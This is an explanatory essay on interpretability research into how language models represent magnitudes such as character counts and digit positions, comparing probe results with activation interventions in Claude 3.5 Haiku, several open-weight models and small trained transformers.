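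### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line

Old e-mails, source code and scanned books often have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long so far, ending in "also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first. In the paper's second version, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

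The input doesn't state how many characters a token has. To predict a line break, the model has to learn each token's length, add up the lengths since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

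A linear probe on an early layer predicts the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't represent the count along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions. Ten features, which are directions found by an unsupervised method, each cover a stretch of this curve. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to counts of about 45 to 65. The stretches widen as the count grows, much as people's sense of number becomes coarser for larger quantities.

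The model builds the count from rough estimates made by several attention heads in the first layer, which are units that draw information from earlier tokens. These heads multiply the number of tokens since the line break by a typical token length and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

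The curve matters when attention next compares the count with the line width. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them. A line with 42 of 50 characters would then score 2,100, and so would one with 20 of 105, although the first is almost full and the second mostly empty. With a curve, the head can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger width. The score then peaks when a line is nearly full, whatever its width. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets. One responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs differs between the two cases.

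Late in the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with interventions. They erased the main directions of the count at one early layer and used the same number of random directions as a baseline. Erasing the count directions greatly increased the model's prediction error at line breaks, but had little effect elsewhere. They also replaced one count with another:

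new state = old state − average state for the true count + average state for count c.

Making this change within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Substituting the remaining space in the same way tests a specific threshold. A space, "aluminum" and a full stop need ten characters, so the model should stop breaking the line once the substituted space reaches ten. The substitutions did shift the model's choice between the word and the break. Because they concern only one sentence, they are better evidence that the count can control a line break than of how reliably it does.

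The researchers also tested the model by changing the text. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in records of code changes, where it can make sense to count from the marker. When the researchers inserted @@ into the sentence about aluminium without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Of the 180 two-character sequences they tried, most lowered the probability of a break moderately from 0.79, while a few, mostly code symbols such as >> and ||, lowered it sharply. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

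Inserting @@ also misleads the model when it has to say which of two texts is shorter. It picks the text that contains @@, unless the part after the marker is longer than the other text. One would expect this error if the count restarts at the marker. This test also avoids the artificial hidden states that swaps can create, because its altered states come from real input.

### The same count in open models

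In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same structure in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, and fitted linear probes to predict the number of characters since the last break. Where they report accuracy only for a model family, the table shows the family's range.

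| Model | Breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 0.363 | 6 |

The average hidden states again formed ordered curves in most models, though mainly within three dimensions and in later layers than in Haiku. GPT-2 did poorly at the task, and its curve was less orderly. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 percent of breaks, while the smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8 percent. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training text matters more.

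The replication supports the geometry but not the mechanism, because it included no interventions. Its probe scores are also a poor guide to whether a model uses the structure. Pythia 160M has a much higher R² than Gemma 3 4B but predicts far fewer line breaks than any model in the Gemma 3 family. Because every line had the same width, the remaining space was always 150 minus the count, so a probe for one would work equally well for the other. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the line width.

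### When length is the right answer

In this task, the magnitude that the model represents is a surface feature. The task requires Haiku to track the length of a stretch of text, and the interventions show that it uses this length. An internal state that tracks length is therefore an artifact only when a researcher reports it as a representation of something else. For example, a probe that detects digit count in the first layer of Llama 2 may have found a real internal variable, but it would be a mistake to call that variable the number's value.

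A probe for the number of characters since the line break could also be relying on the number of tokens, since the two rise together. Tokens in the Haiku study average about 4.5 characters. If their lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5, token count alone predicts character count with an R² of roughly 0.95 in either study. Haiku's R² of 0.985 exceeds that, and the model's heads do correct for token length. None of the open models reaches 0.95, so their probes could be reading a noisy token count.

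Gurnee and colleagues had a related problem early on. They first probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width, and made little progress until they used the features to work out what to look for.

### Values that a probe finds but the answer does not need

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a known formula, so that they could say in advance which intermediate values a model might use. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

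answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For 255 in base 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and position 2 is empty, so the answer for position 2 is 00. The researchers trained three small ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83 percent correct on combinations of number and base absent from training.

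The formula suggests that a model first computes the power B^D, then the quotient N / B^D, then the answer. Linear probes found all three. At the token for D, they reached an R² of 1.00 for the power and 0.96 for the quotient, and late in the network at the output positions they reached 0.94 for the answer. A regression on N, B and D themselves reached only 0.25 for the power, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer.

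Probes could already predict the power and the quotient well from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases almost as well as after training. One likely reason is that the probe data contained only ten bases. With so few combinations of base and position, a probe can assign the right power to each combination if the hidden state merely identifies it, just as a probe can assign rough coordinates to a place if the hidden state identifies only its country.

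Darade and Thorat first blocked attention to the token for D to find out what the output positions take from it. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 percent, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 cut accuracy to 35 percent. The model therefore depends on information taken from that token in the early layers. The quotient is already readable in those layers, so timing alone could not show whether the model uses it.

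They then swapped what the output positions read from this token, using donor questions that differed from the original in only one of the three inputs. For example, the answer for 255 in base 16 at position 1 is 15. If the output received the quotient, a donor with N = 100 should change the answer to 6, because 100/16 rounds down to 6. If the output received only the position, the answer should stay at 15.

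| Donor differs in | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions thus get the requested position from this token and do not use the quotient, although a probe can decode the quotient there almost perfectly. A search for the models' most important connections found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which meet only at the output. With about a fifth of the candidate connections kept, the models still reached 93.4 percent accuracy.

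The study doesn't show how the output positions compute the answer, and they may well form a quotient of their own. The networks are also small and trained on one task. But the evidence about the tested route is unusually clear. The same swap did nothing for N and B but worked almost perfectly for D, so the two null results can't be due to a swap that was too weak or in the wrong place.

### When an intervention fails

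Most failed interventions lack such a comparison, and a failure along one direction doesn't prove that the model ignores a quantity. One reason is that the representation may be curved. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight push from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day lies. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with paths along the curve in Llama 3.1 8B, using weekdays, months, letters and ages. The model's answers passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order along the curve but jumped along the straight path, where unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. On average, straight paths took the outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range of answers as paths along the curve did. *The Shape of Beliefs*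 (2026) reports a similar contrast for steering a model's estimate of the average of a set of numbers.

This could explain why Zhu and colleagues failed to set an answer to a chosen value by shifting the model's states along a straight line. However, Wurgaft and colleagues built their curves from late-layer states grouped by the correct answer. Moving along such a curve shows that the geometry controls the answer the model is about to give, but it is weaker evidence of how the model represented the numbers in the question.

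A test can also miss an effect that appears only in later output. Of the 22 directions that Juan and colleagues found, 13 had almost no influence on the digit the model was about to write. A researcher who checked only that digit would have concluded that the model doesn't use them. But when two answers shared their first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping in the other run's state along these directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the next digit to the other answer's in 77.6 percent of cases.

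Redundancy is harder to deal with. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that if two components can each produce an answer, removing only one doesn't change the answer, so testing one component at a time misses both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that the altered states may have played a causal role even if the answer doesn't change.

A better intervention may also succeed where a push fails, but both have to be judged by the same outcome. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of geometry problems, pushing hidden states along the average difference between two classes never produced the intended answer on one task. In a related task, restoring the original hidden states at an early layer recovered a probe's prediction in 75 to 84 percent of cases. That doesn't show that the model's answer recovered, so the contrast is weaker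 evidence than it appears that the model uses the structure.

These objections are sound, but without limits they could be used to defend any claim that a model uses a structure, whatever the negative results. A failed push along a probe's direction is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the structure. A failed swap of the whole hidden state is stronger evidence, because it replaces everything encoded at that token and layer, whether linearly or along a curve, so the model could only be using a copy stored elsewhere. The evidence is strongest when the same swap at the same token and layer succeeds for a different quantity. Anyone who still maintains that the model uses the magnitude should say where else it is stored and which intervention would reveal it.
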